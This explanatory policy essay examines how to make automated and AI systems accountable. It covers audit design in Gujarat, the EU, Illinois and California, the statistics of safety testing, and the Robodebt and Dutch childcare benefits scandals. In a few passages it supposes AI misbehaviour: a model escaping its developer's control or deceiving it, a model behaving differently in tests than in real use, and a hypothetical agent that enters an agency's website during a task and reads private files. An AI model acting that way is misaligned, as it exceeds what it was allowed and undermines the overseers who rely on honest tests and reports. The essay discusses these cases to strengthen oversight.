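Duflo and colleagues argue that these measures depend on one another. If an outsider assigns the auditor but nobody rechecks the readings, the plant can still secretly pay the auditor for a good report. If somebody rechecks the readings but the plant picks its auditor, auditors can still win business by being known as lenient. Neither measure works well if the fee is too low to pay for an honest audit. Companies can still pay for audits under these conditions. In Gujarat's statewide scheme, plants now pay a fixed cost themselves but can't choose the auditor or negotiate the price.

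Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees in 2015, and software now matches auditors to plants. But 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) found that the state still hadn't introduced the on-site rechecks, and officials read the reports at their desks instead. A former official said the regulator had taken up only the "practicable" suggestions. The rechecks are probably what a dishonest auditor fears most, so the statewide scheme may work less well than the experiment did.

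Rechecking was also unusually easy in Gujarat, because an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions and compare them with a legal limit. In home support, a second team could repeat part of an auditor's case review to check whether the auditor had reported honestly, but both could still be wrong about how many hours of support people need.

### Europe's largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Every year, each must assess how its service, including its recommendation algorithms, could spread illegal content or harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or children. It must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks.

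An outside auditor checks compliance every year. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee can't depend on the result, and a firm that has recently advised the platform on the same matters can't do the audit. If the auditor finds fault, the platform has a month to set out what it will change or justify not changing it. The European Commission receives the full report, and the public gets a version without confidential information.

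The DSA also lets researchers approved by a national regulator request a platform's internal data to study these risks. Detailed rules for this took effect in October 2025. The platform doesn't pay these researchers, and they can ask questions that neither the platform nor its auditor thought of.

Platforms published their first audit reports in late 2024. The auditors identified specific faults, but some gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the ones people most wanted to know about. The auditors also had no benchmark for judging whether a measure was "effective". An auditor can easily check whether a platform has a complaints form, but not how much less anxious teenagers would be with a different recommendation algorithm.

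Under the DSA, the Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. It issued its first such fine in December 2025, ordering X to pay €120 million over misleading blue ticks, an inadequate public library of adverts and obstacles to researchers. The investigation had taken two years, and the harder question of whether X did enough about illegal content and disinformation was still open. As with WISeR, the overseer first reached a result on problems that were easy to observe.

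### Illinois and California

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York already required such developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. DLA Piper (2026) considers the three laws very similar apart from the audits, and Cooley (2026) sees the audits as a significant change from letting companies report on themselves.

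The audits begin in 2028 and apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a framework for managing *catastrophic risks*. These include incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, because a model helped someone make a biological weapon or escaped its developer's control. The auditor checks whether the developer follows the framework and meets the law's other safety and transparency requirements.

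Each developer writes its own framework, including the thresholds at which a model counts as dangerous. The law requires the framework to cover ten topics but doesn't set the thresholds, so a developer with a weak framework could pass its audit more easily than one with a demanding framework. The law also penalises developers for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them another reason to promise little.

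The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an auditor may still hope the developer will hire it again next year. Gujarat's old system also had certificates, a limit on repeat audits and penalties for cheating, yet nearly a third of its readings were false.

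California passed two laws in September 2026. Under the first, SB 813, the state will designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations", but no developer has to use one. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an auditor may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses. The state must publish its criteria by January 2028 and decide when to suspend an auditor, for example over a conflict of interest. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's sponsor, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible.

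The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors, CIO Dive reports. A version of the bill posted on CalMatters sets a deadline of January 2029 and lets people report misconduct by registered auditors.

| | Gujarat experiment | DSA | Illinois | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, by lottery | The platform | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit |
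| Who pays | A central pool | The platform | The developer | The developer |
| What the auditor can see | Emissions, in three visits a year | Relevant data and premises | All materials "reasonably necessary" | The law doesn't specify |
| Who reads the report | The regulator and the plant | The Commission in full, the public in part | The state and the public, both with redactions | The law doesn't specify |
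| What can follow | Fines, closure, loss of water and power | Fines of up to 6% of turnover | Fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million | The auditor can lose its designation, and a court can consider the audit |

The weakest part of the Illinois law may be that it gives the state no explicit right to the full report. The developer can remove trade secrets and security details before sending the report to the state. It has to describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, but officials can't judge the justification properly without seeing what was removed. In Europe, the Commission receives unredacted reports.

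The fines are also small. For a developer with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue, while the maximum fine under the DSA would be $30 million.

Illinois could borrow from both Gujarat and California. It already charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could collect audit fees in the same way. An official could then draw each auditor at random from a list like California's, after removing firms with a conflict of interest. This would give less protection if very few firms qualified. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, but if only three could audit AI developers, each would audit the same developer about every third year on average.

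### Voluntary promises

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside the developer, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same.

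An embedded evaluator could notice a problem months before a yearly auditor would, while the developer can still change its plans. But working closely with people makes it harder to judge them. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't remain impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. The Dutch oversight boards that became sparring partners for management had a similar problem.

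Anyone assessing such a promise should ask who can dismiss the evaluator, whether she can publish without the company's permission, and whom she can turn to if the company ignores her. If the company controls all three, she is closer to an adviser than to a forum. Her work could still make the model safer, but outsiders would have to take the company's word that it had.

### What an auditor can certify

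An Illinois auditor will sign a statement about compliance, but most readers will want to know whether the model is safe. The absence of a catastrophe so far is weak evidence that it is safe, because a system with a 10% chance of causing one each year would still have a 59% chance of going five years without one.

Tests can detect common failures more easily than rare ones. If a developer runs n independent tests and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. So 300 clean tests are compatible with a failure rate of 1%. If people put the model in the tested situation a million times a year, it could fail 10,000 times. To support a claim that it fails less than once in a million uses, the developer would need about 3 million clean tests. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave the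 same way in tests as in real use.

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that answers 20% or more of 100 difficult questions about making a dangerous pathogen. The model answers 18%. An auditor can establish that the developer tested the version it released, finished before the release date and didn't leave out worse results. A second team could repeat a random fifth of the tests, as the engineers did in Gujarat. But with only 100 questions the margin of error is about 7.5 points, so a similar set of questions could easily have produced a score above 20%.

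The auditor also can't certify that 20% is the right threshold, or that someone who can answer these questions could make the pathogen. Her report should state those limits next to the result, because a bare "pass" would encourage readers to think she had checked the danger itself.

One alternative is a *safety case*, which engineers use in fields such as nuclear power. The developer argues that the system is safe enough for a particular use and gives evidence for each step of the argument. An auditor can then challenge the weakest step, such as the assumption that amateurs can't get round the model's refusals. How much of the remaining risk to accept is partly a political question, so a legislature or regulator should decide it rather than a firm the developer hired.

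### Finding out about an incident

Auditors visit once a year, so a forum also needs to hear about problems between visits. Suppose a developer's AI agent, while doing a task for someone else, gets into the home-support agency's website and reads private files. The agency may not notice, and the developer, which may have the only record of what happened, has little reason to check it.

Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a *critical safety incident*. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Reading the files of 100,000 disabled people would probably not count unless it involved such deception. The 72 hours start only when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened, so a developer that rarely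 checks its logs could report an incident months after it happened and still meet the deadline.

The report goes to the state, and the law doesn't require the developer to tell the organisation whose files the agent read. A better rule would require developers to monitor their agents and promptly notify anyone whose system an agent enters without permission, even if it does no damage. Parliament could then question both the agency's director and the developer while the logs still exist. If the developer is based abroad, parliament may be unable to compel its executives to attend, so the country's law should require the developer to appoint a local representative who must answer parliament's questions.

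Employees may know about an incident first. Illinois bans retaliation against safety staff who report serious dangers to the state, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns internally. Their reports to the state provide information that doesn't depend on what the developer shows its auditor.

### The case against compulsory audits

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as premature. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber argued that AI auditing lacks objective standards, so a register would "promote inconsistent or questionable audit quality" and create distrust. The objection also applies to Illinois, where audits must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" even though experts still disagree about how to test for catastrophic risks.

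The head of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, replied that businesses couldn't work without audited financial statements. The history of financial auditing partly supports both sides. The United States began requiring audits of listed companies in the 1930s, before the profession had settled many of its standards. In 1938 it emerged that the drug company McKesson & Robbins had reported inventory that didn't exist, and that its auditors had never checked it. The profession then made checking inventory a standard procedure. So standards can develop after audits become compulsory, but investors may lose money because of early mistakes.

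Developers also have good reason to worry about security, because someone who stole an auditor's laptop could get valuable secrets or learn how to misuse a model. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and restrict copying and note-taking. But if an auditor can't keep notes, nobody can properly recheck her work. The developer should have to preserve her working papers in a secure room where a second team chosen by the state can read them.

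Cost is a weaker objection for companies of this size. A $5 million audit (an invented figure) would cost a developer at the Illinois threshold 1% of its revenue, and a developer with revenue of $20 billion 0.025%. Developers below the threshold don't need an audit. Compliance could become more expensive if several states set different rules, but Illinois allows developers to follow an equivalent federal law instead, if there is one.

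Voluntary audits would avoid most of these problems and may be a sensible way to test methods before 2028. But they can't replace compulsory audits, because the developers with the most to hide are the least likely to volunteer. Illinois could reasonably begin with facts that auditors already know how to check, such as whether a developer ran the tests it reported and whether anyone had the power to stop a release. It could then add requirements as the methods improve.

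## Imposing consequences and repairing harm

Suppose a case review finds that the home-support agency gives too little to people who live alone. Somebody still has to correct the awards, pay what the agency owes and keep the fault from coming back. No single consequence does all three, so a forum usually has to combine several.

| Consequence | What it achieves | Who bears the cost | Use in home support |
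|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing decisions | People get what the law entitles them to | The budget that owed it anyway | Two more hours a week |
| Compensation | Makes up for some past losses | Taxpayers, but the money reaches the people harmed | £2,080 for each year of a two-hour shortfall |
| Suspending the system | Prevents new harm | Applicants, if decisions slow down | Caseworkers decide the cases of people who live alone |
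| Expiry unless renewed | Forces a fresh decision even without a scandal | The agency, which has to make its case again | Permission ends after three years |
| Budget conditions | Give managers a reason to finish the repair | The agency's other projects | No new software until the agency has made its back payments |
| Dismissal or discipline | Removes or deters people who acted badly | The person responsible | A director who hid the fault |
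| Fines | Deter companies that want to keep their profits | Shareholders, or taxpayers if the body is public | A contractor that falsified its tests |
| Public censure | Puts the facts on record | The reputation of those named | A finding that the director must answer in parliament |

A £10 million fine on a private contractor takes money from its shareholders, who can replace the managers, but the home-support agency has no shareholders. If the finance ministry covers the agency's fine, taxpayers pay it, and the money usually goes back to the same treasury. If the ministry refuses, the agency can buy 500,000 fewer hours of care at £20 each, and some of the people who lose hours will be those it had already given less care than they were due. The Dutch privacy regulator fined the country's tax administration a total of €6.45 million in 2021 and 2022, which mostly moved money from one part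 of the state to another. Britain's data protection regulator has fined public bodies sparingly since 2022 for this reason.

Expiry, personal discipline and public censure largely avoid the problem. So does a budget condition that exempts the money for care. Compensation also comes from taxpayers, but the agency owes it to particular people.

### How Robodebt worked

From July 2015 the Australian government used software known as Robodebt to look for people who had received too much welfare. Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, because the law based each payment on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office had only totals from employers, often for a whole year. Robodebt spread each total evenly over the fortnights it covered and treated any difference from the reported income as a sign of overpayment.

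Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and spent the other half on benefits. She correctly reported no income for those 13 fortnights, but the software averaged her earnings over the whole year, to A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits fell by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 (a simplified rule), it would calculate a debt of A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in total. She owed nothing, but she had to prove it, sometimes with payslips from years before.

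A Royal Commission later found that this averaging did not comply with the Social Security Act, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Lawyers in the Department of Social Services had warned of the problem in 2014, before Cabinet approved the scheme. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against averaging and the Ombudsman investigated. In 2018 an outside law firm advised the department that the method was unlawful, but the department left the advice as a draft. The public service union, the CPSU, says in *Government response Robodebt Royal Commission Report* that managers ignored, silenced and even threatened frontline staff who spoke out.

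The Royal Commission concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the beginning of 2017. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) cites evidence of about 220,000 reviews before then and 929,000 from then on. The ministers who published it were political opponents of those who had run the scheme, but the figures come from an exhibit at the inquiry. If the figures are right, stopping in early 2017 would have prevented about four-fifths of the reviews.

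The government conceded a test case in the Federal Court in November 2019. By then it had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against 433,000 people, according to Jones's *Fearful and forceless*, and had collected more than A$750 million, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*. In 2021 the court approved a settlement that SBS values at A$1.8 billion. Most of this was refunds and cancelled debts, and only A$112 million was compensation, less than A$300 a person before legal costs.

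In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million after the victims' lawyers used evidence from the Royal Commission to reopen the case. The Commission could not pay victims itself, but its evidence helped them get more money. Some of the harm was beyond repair. SBS reports a family's account of a man who took his own life hours after getting a debt notice.

### What happened to the officials

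The Royal Commissioner, Catherine Holmes, delivered her report in July 2023. It made 57 recommendations, according to The New Daily's *‘Gross betrayal’* (2023), but the government counts 56 and calls the last one a "closing observation". The government rejected that one, which would have ended the special protection of Cabinet documents from freedom-of-information requests. It accepted 49 of the others in full and seven in principle, according to The Canberra Times' *Govt responds to robodebt royal commission*.

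The public service commissioner investigated 16 current and former officials and reported in September 2024 that 12 of them had broken the code of conduct a total of 97 times. Most had already left, so the reprimands, fines and demotions applied only to those still employed. The government has promised to let the commissioner make disciplinary findings against former officials too.

Holmes also referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. It refused to investigate in June 2024, agreed to do so after an outside review, and published its findings in March 2026. The Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* names two people who engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, intentionally misled officials who were preparing the Cabinet submission in 2015. Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at the Department of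 Social Services, intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The Point's *Robodebt findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that both had retired. The Commission did not refer either of them to prosecutors, because key admissions they had made to it were inadmissible in a criminal court.

The Commission cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet and later became prime minister.

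### What remains undone in 2026

The anti-corruption commission says the government has carried out the recommendations about preparing budget proposals and responding to the Ombudsman. But Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. Holmes recommended that the government "consider" such a law and a body to audit automation. The government accepted both recommendations and held a consultation that ended in January 2025. In July 2026 it put the attorney-general in charge of developing a framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. By early November it had not announced when a draft would appear, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính* (2026).

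In September, the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), which sets out rules on disclosure, human override for high-risk decisions and fast reviews. It is still before the House of Representatives. In a narrow sense the government may have done what it agreed to, since it can go on considering a reform for years. An inquiry that wants a law should recommend that the government legislate by a specific date.

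### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents received advances towards childcare costs and settled the account later. From 2013 the tax administration used a model to choose which applications its staff should check. O'Sullivan (2026), in *How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality*, writes that the model treated dual nationality and low income as signs of fraud, and that the authorities wrongly accused tens of thousands of families.

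The harshest rule did not depend on software. Parents had to pay part of the cost themselves, and if a mother who received €10,000 couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her share, the tax administration could reclaim all €10,000. Robodebt ended soon after its victims got a proper hearing in a federal court, but Dutch parents went to court for years and lost, because the highest administrative court upheld the agency's mistaken reading of the law until October 2019.

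The Dutch national ombudsman called for compensation for one group of families in August 2017. Journalists and two members of parliament kept asking questions, and in December 2020 a parliamentary committee described an "unprecedented injustice" and criticised ministers, officials, parliament and the courts for it. The government resigned in January 2021, only two months before elections. Mark Rutte stayed on as caretaker and then became prime minister again. The resignation acknowledged that the whole cabinet was responsible, but did not in itself repair the harm to the families.

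Before it fell, the government promised €30,000 to every recognised victim. It chose a flat sum for speed, but nearly 70,000 people eventually applied, and staff had to work out who qualified, which more than 40,000 did. Families who had lost more than €30,000 needed a full individual assessment, often from old and incomplete files, and could then apply to a separate committee for further damages. The estimated cost rose from about €500 million in 2020 to more than €5 billion in 2022, and some families were still waiting in 2025.

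| Stage | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | From July 2015 | By 2014 |
| Discovery | Legal warning in 2014, public criticism from early 2017 | Ombudsman's report in August 2017 |
| Court ruling | November 2019 | October 2019 |
| Admission | Concession in court in 2019, apology in June 2020 | Resignation of the responsible junior minister in December 2019 |
| Repair | Refunds from July 2020, settlements in 2021 and 2025 | €30,000 payments from early 2021, individual claims still open in 2025 |

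In both countries, more than two years passed between a serious public warning and the ruling that ended the practice.

### Paying people without making them apply

Australia could refund money fairly quickly because it had records of what it had taken from each person. The home-support agency has a harder job because it has no record of how many hours each person should have had. Once reviewers have identified a fault, though, the agency can rerun its records to find the people affected and estimate what it owes them.

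The agency makes 8,000 wrongly low awards a year, with an average shortfall of £2,080, so it owes about £16.6 million for each year. If only 5% of those people claim, the same share as appealed, it pays £832,000 and keeps the rest. When people have to apply for redress, the agency therefore saves money by not telling them it underpaid them. Staff at the Australian agencies that the Commonwealth Ombudsman examined handled requests for financial redress in a way he called defensive, passive and secretive.

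The agency should have to pay a standard amount without waiting for a claim. People with larger losses, such as a daughter who gave up her job, could ask a separate team for more, so that thousands of simple payments don't delay the worst cases.

### Triggers that need no benchmark

Officials who discover a fault in their own programme have many reasons to wait for more evidence. A *trigger* is a rule, written before anything goes wrong, that starts a fixed response when a specific condition is met. Outsiders must be able to verify the condition without knowing the right award for each person.

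| Condition | Automatic response | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| In a case review, even the low end of the estimated error rate for a named group is above 10% | Caseworkers decide that group's cases, and nobody's hours fall meanwhile | The range for people who live alone is 19% to 31%, so the response starts |
| Ten successful appeals in three months have the same cause | The agency searches all its records within 30 days | 100 such appeals a year would reach ten in about five weeks |
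| A new version cuts a group's average award by more than half an hour without the minister's approval | The old version returns | Version 4.2 would fail on its first day |
| A tribunal or a government lawyer concludes that the method is unlawful | The agency stops using it against anyone until a court has ruled | Not yet needed |
| The agency misses a case review or refuses access to files | Permission to use the algorithm lapses | The agency can't avoid a bad result by not looking |

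The audit office should decide whether the first condition applies. The ombudsman should decide which appeals have the same cause, because the agency could otherwise file ten similar complaints under ten headings. The minister could cancel a response only by giving parliament written reasons.

The first trigger has to apply to groups because the overall error rate of 8% would not set it off. Allowing for reviewers' own mistakes widens the range for people who live alone to roughly 17% to 33%, still well above the 10% threshold. A group whose true error rate is exactly 10% has about a 2.5% chance of setting off the trigger by luck, and with 20 such groups the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. The office should therefore name a few groups in advance and make the first response cheap and easy to undo. The 10% threshold can't be derived from the data, so parliament should choose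 it.

The fourth rule would have forced a decision on Robodebt by 2017 at the latest, and probably before it started. An agency could try to evade the rule by never finalising the advice. Holmes recommended that departments have draft legal advice finalised within three months of receiving it, or record why it was not.

A suspended system also needs a condition for restarting. In October 2026 Australia's employment department confirmed that it would resume some of its most severe automated welfare penalties, more than two years after it began suspending them over faulty software and unlawful decisions. It says it is making the necessary software changes and improving training. Advocates object that the government has not shown how it fixed the problems (Brookes, 2026, *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*). An outside body should have to test the repair before the penalties return.

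### When consequences do harm

A forum under public pressure may punish whoever is easiest to blame. In home support that would be the caseworker who signed for nine hours, though she chose neither the proxy nor the budget. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* complains that ministers, by contrast, can escape responsibility by saying "I was not advised". The anti-corruption commission accepted that Morrison was entitled to rely on his department, and a minister can't personally check every point of law. Holmes proposed attaching the legal advice to the proposal that goes to Cabinet, so that ministers could no longer say nobody had told them.

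Fear of punishment can also make staff too cautious. If caseworkers face discipline only when an award is too low, they may add an hour to all 100,000 awards. This would cost £104 million a year, and people who were two hours short would still be one hour short. If caseworkers face discipline only for overspending, they will cut hours instead. Worse, people who expect punishment have a reason to hide what they know, as Wilson hid information from the Ombudsman.

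Another danger is that an organisation trying to be accountable in every sense may fail in each. The political scientist Jonathan Koppell called this *multiple accountabilities disorder* in *Pathologies of Accountability* (2005), a study of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. He distinguished five meanings of accountability: transparency, liability, controllability, responsibility and responsiveness. The home-support agency could face this problem if the minister wants uniform awards, a court wants individual judgement, the finance ministry wants lower spending and users want more hours.

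Several forums can also contradict one another about the same events. According to IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals*, the commission cited the risk of inconsistent outcomes and the burden of repeated investigations when it first refused the referrals. Its concern about inconsistency was reasonable, since after the later investigation Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, declared that one inquiry had cleared him of what the other had alleged. But without the second investigation, nobody would have made a formal finding of corruption against Withnell or Wilson. A reasonable compromise is for one forum to gather the evidence and for the others to use it, each deciding only the question within its remit. Where demands on the agency itself conflict, parliament should say which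 takes priority.

### Protecting people who report mistakes

American aviation offers a useful model. Since the 1970s pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise them for it, unless it involved an accident or a crime. Regulators give up some penalties but learn about dangers that inspectors would have missed.

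The home-support agency could offer its caseworkers the same bargain. A caseworker who admits that she approved 30 awards without reading them should keep her job, because her report may help 30 people and show that the workload is impossible. If she approves awards unread again the next month, she should lose that protection. The director should never be protected for concealing a fault, and no promise to staff should reduce what the agency owes the people it harmed.

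In the Robodebt investigation, the anti-corruption commission could compel people to answer even when the answers incriminated them, but prosecutors could not then use those answers against them. This arrangement helped the public learn more but made convictions less likely. A forum that wants both disclosure and convictions should let prosecutors collect their own evidence before it compels anyone to answer.

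### Overseeing the overseers

The anti-corruption commission's first refusal to investigate also shows that overseers can make mistakes. Its commissioner, Paul Brereton, knew one of the six people from the Army Reserve. The commission said he had delegated the decision to a deputy to avoid any perception of a conflict (Robertson, 2025). After hundreds of complaints, the commission's Inspector found that Brereton had remained involved and that the decision was flawed. A former High Court judge then reconsidered the referrals, and the investigation began in April 2025, almost two years after Holmes had made them. The check worked, though slowly, and it depended on the Inspector having no stake in the original decision.

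Appointments need the same care. According to The Point's *Built to fail* (2026), the Centre for Public Integrity, a research group, objects that Australia has no transparent, merit-based and arm's-length process for choosing the commissioner. A multi-party panel could publish its criteria and propose candidates. Parliament can also protect an overseer's funding. In Britain, a committee of MPs examines the National Audit Office's budget before parliament votes on it. Australia's Administrative Review Council, which advised on how officials make and review decisions, lost its funding and stopped work in 2015, the year Robodebt began.

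Overseers should also publish their reasons. The anti-corruption commission heard its Robodebt witnesses in private, partly to protect any future prosecution. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* criticises this, noting that a state commission in New South Wales held public hearings and prosecutors still won convictions. Private hearings can be justified, but the published report must then contain enough evidence for outsiders to judge the conclusions. An audit office can likewise let a foreign counterpart recheck a sample of its case reviews and publish the result.

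None of this helps if the government can ignore overseers' recommendations. The law should give it 90 days to accept or reject each one, with reasons. For each recommendation it accepts, the government should name the official who will carry it out and set a deadline. The audit office should report every year on what has changed, and if a deadline is missed, the minister should have to explain the delay to parliament in person.
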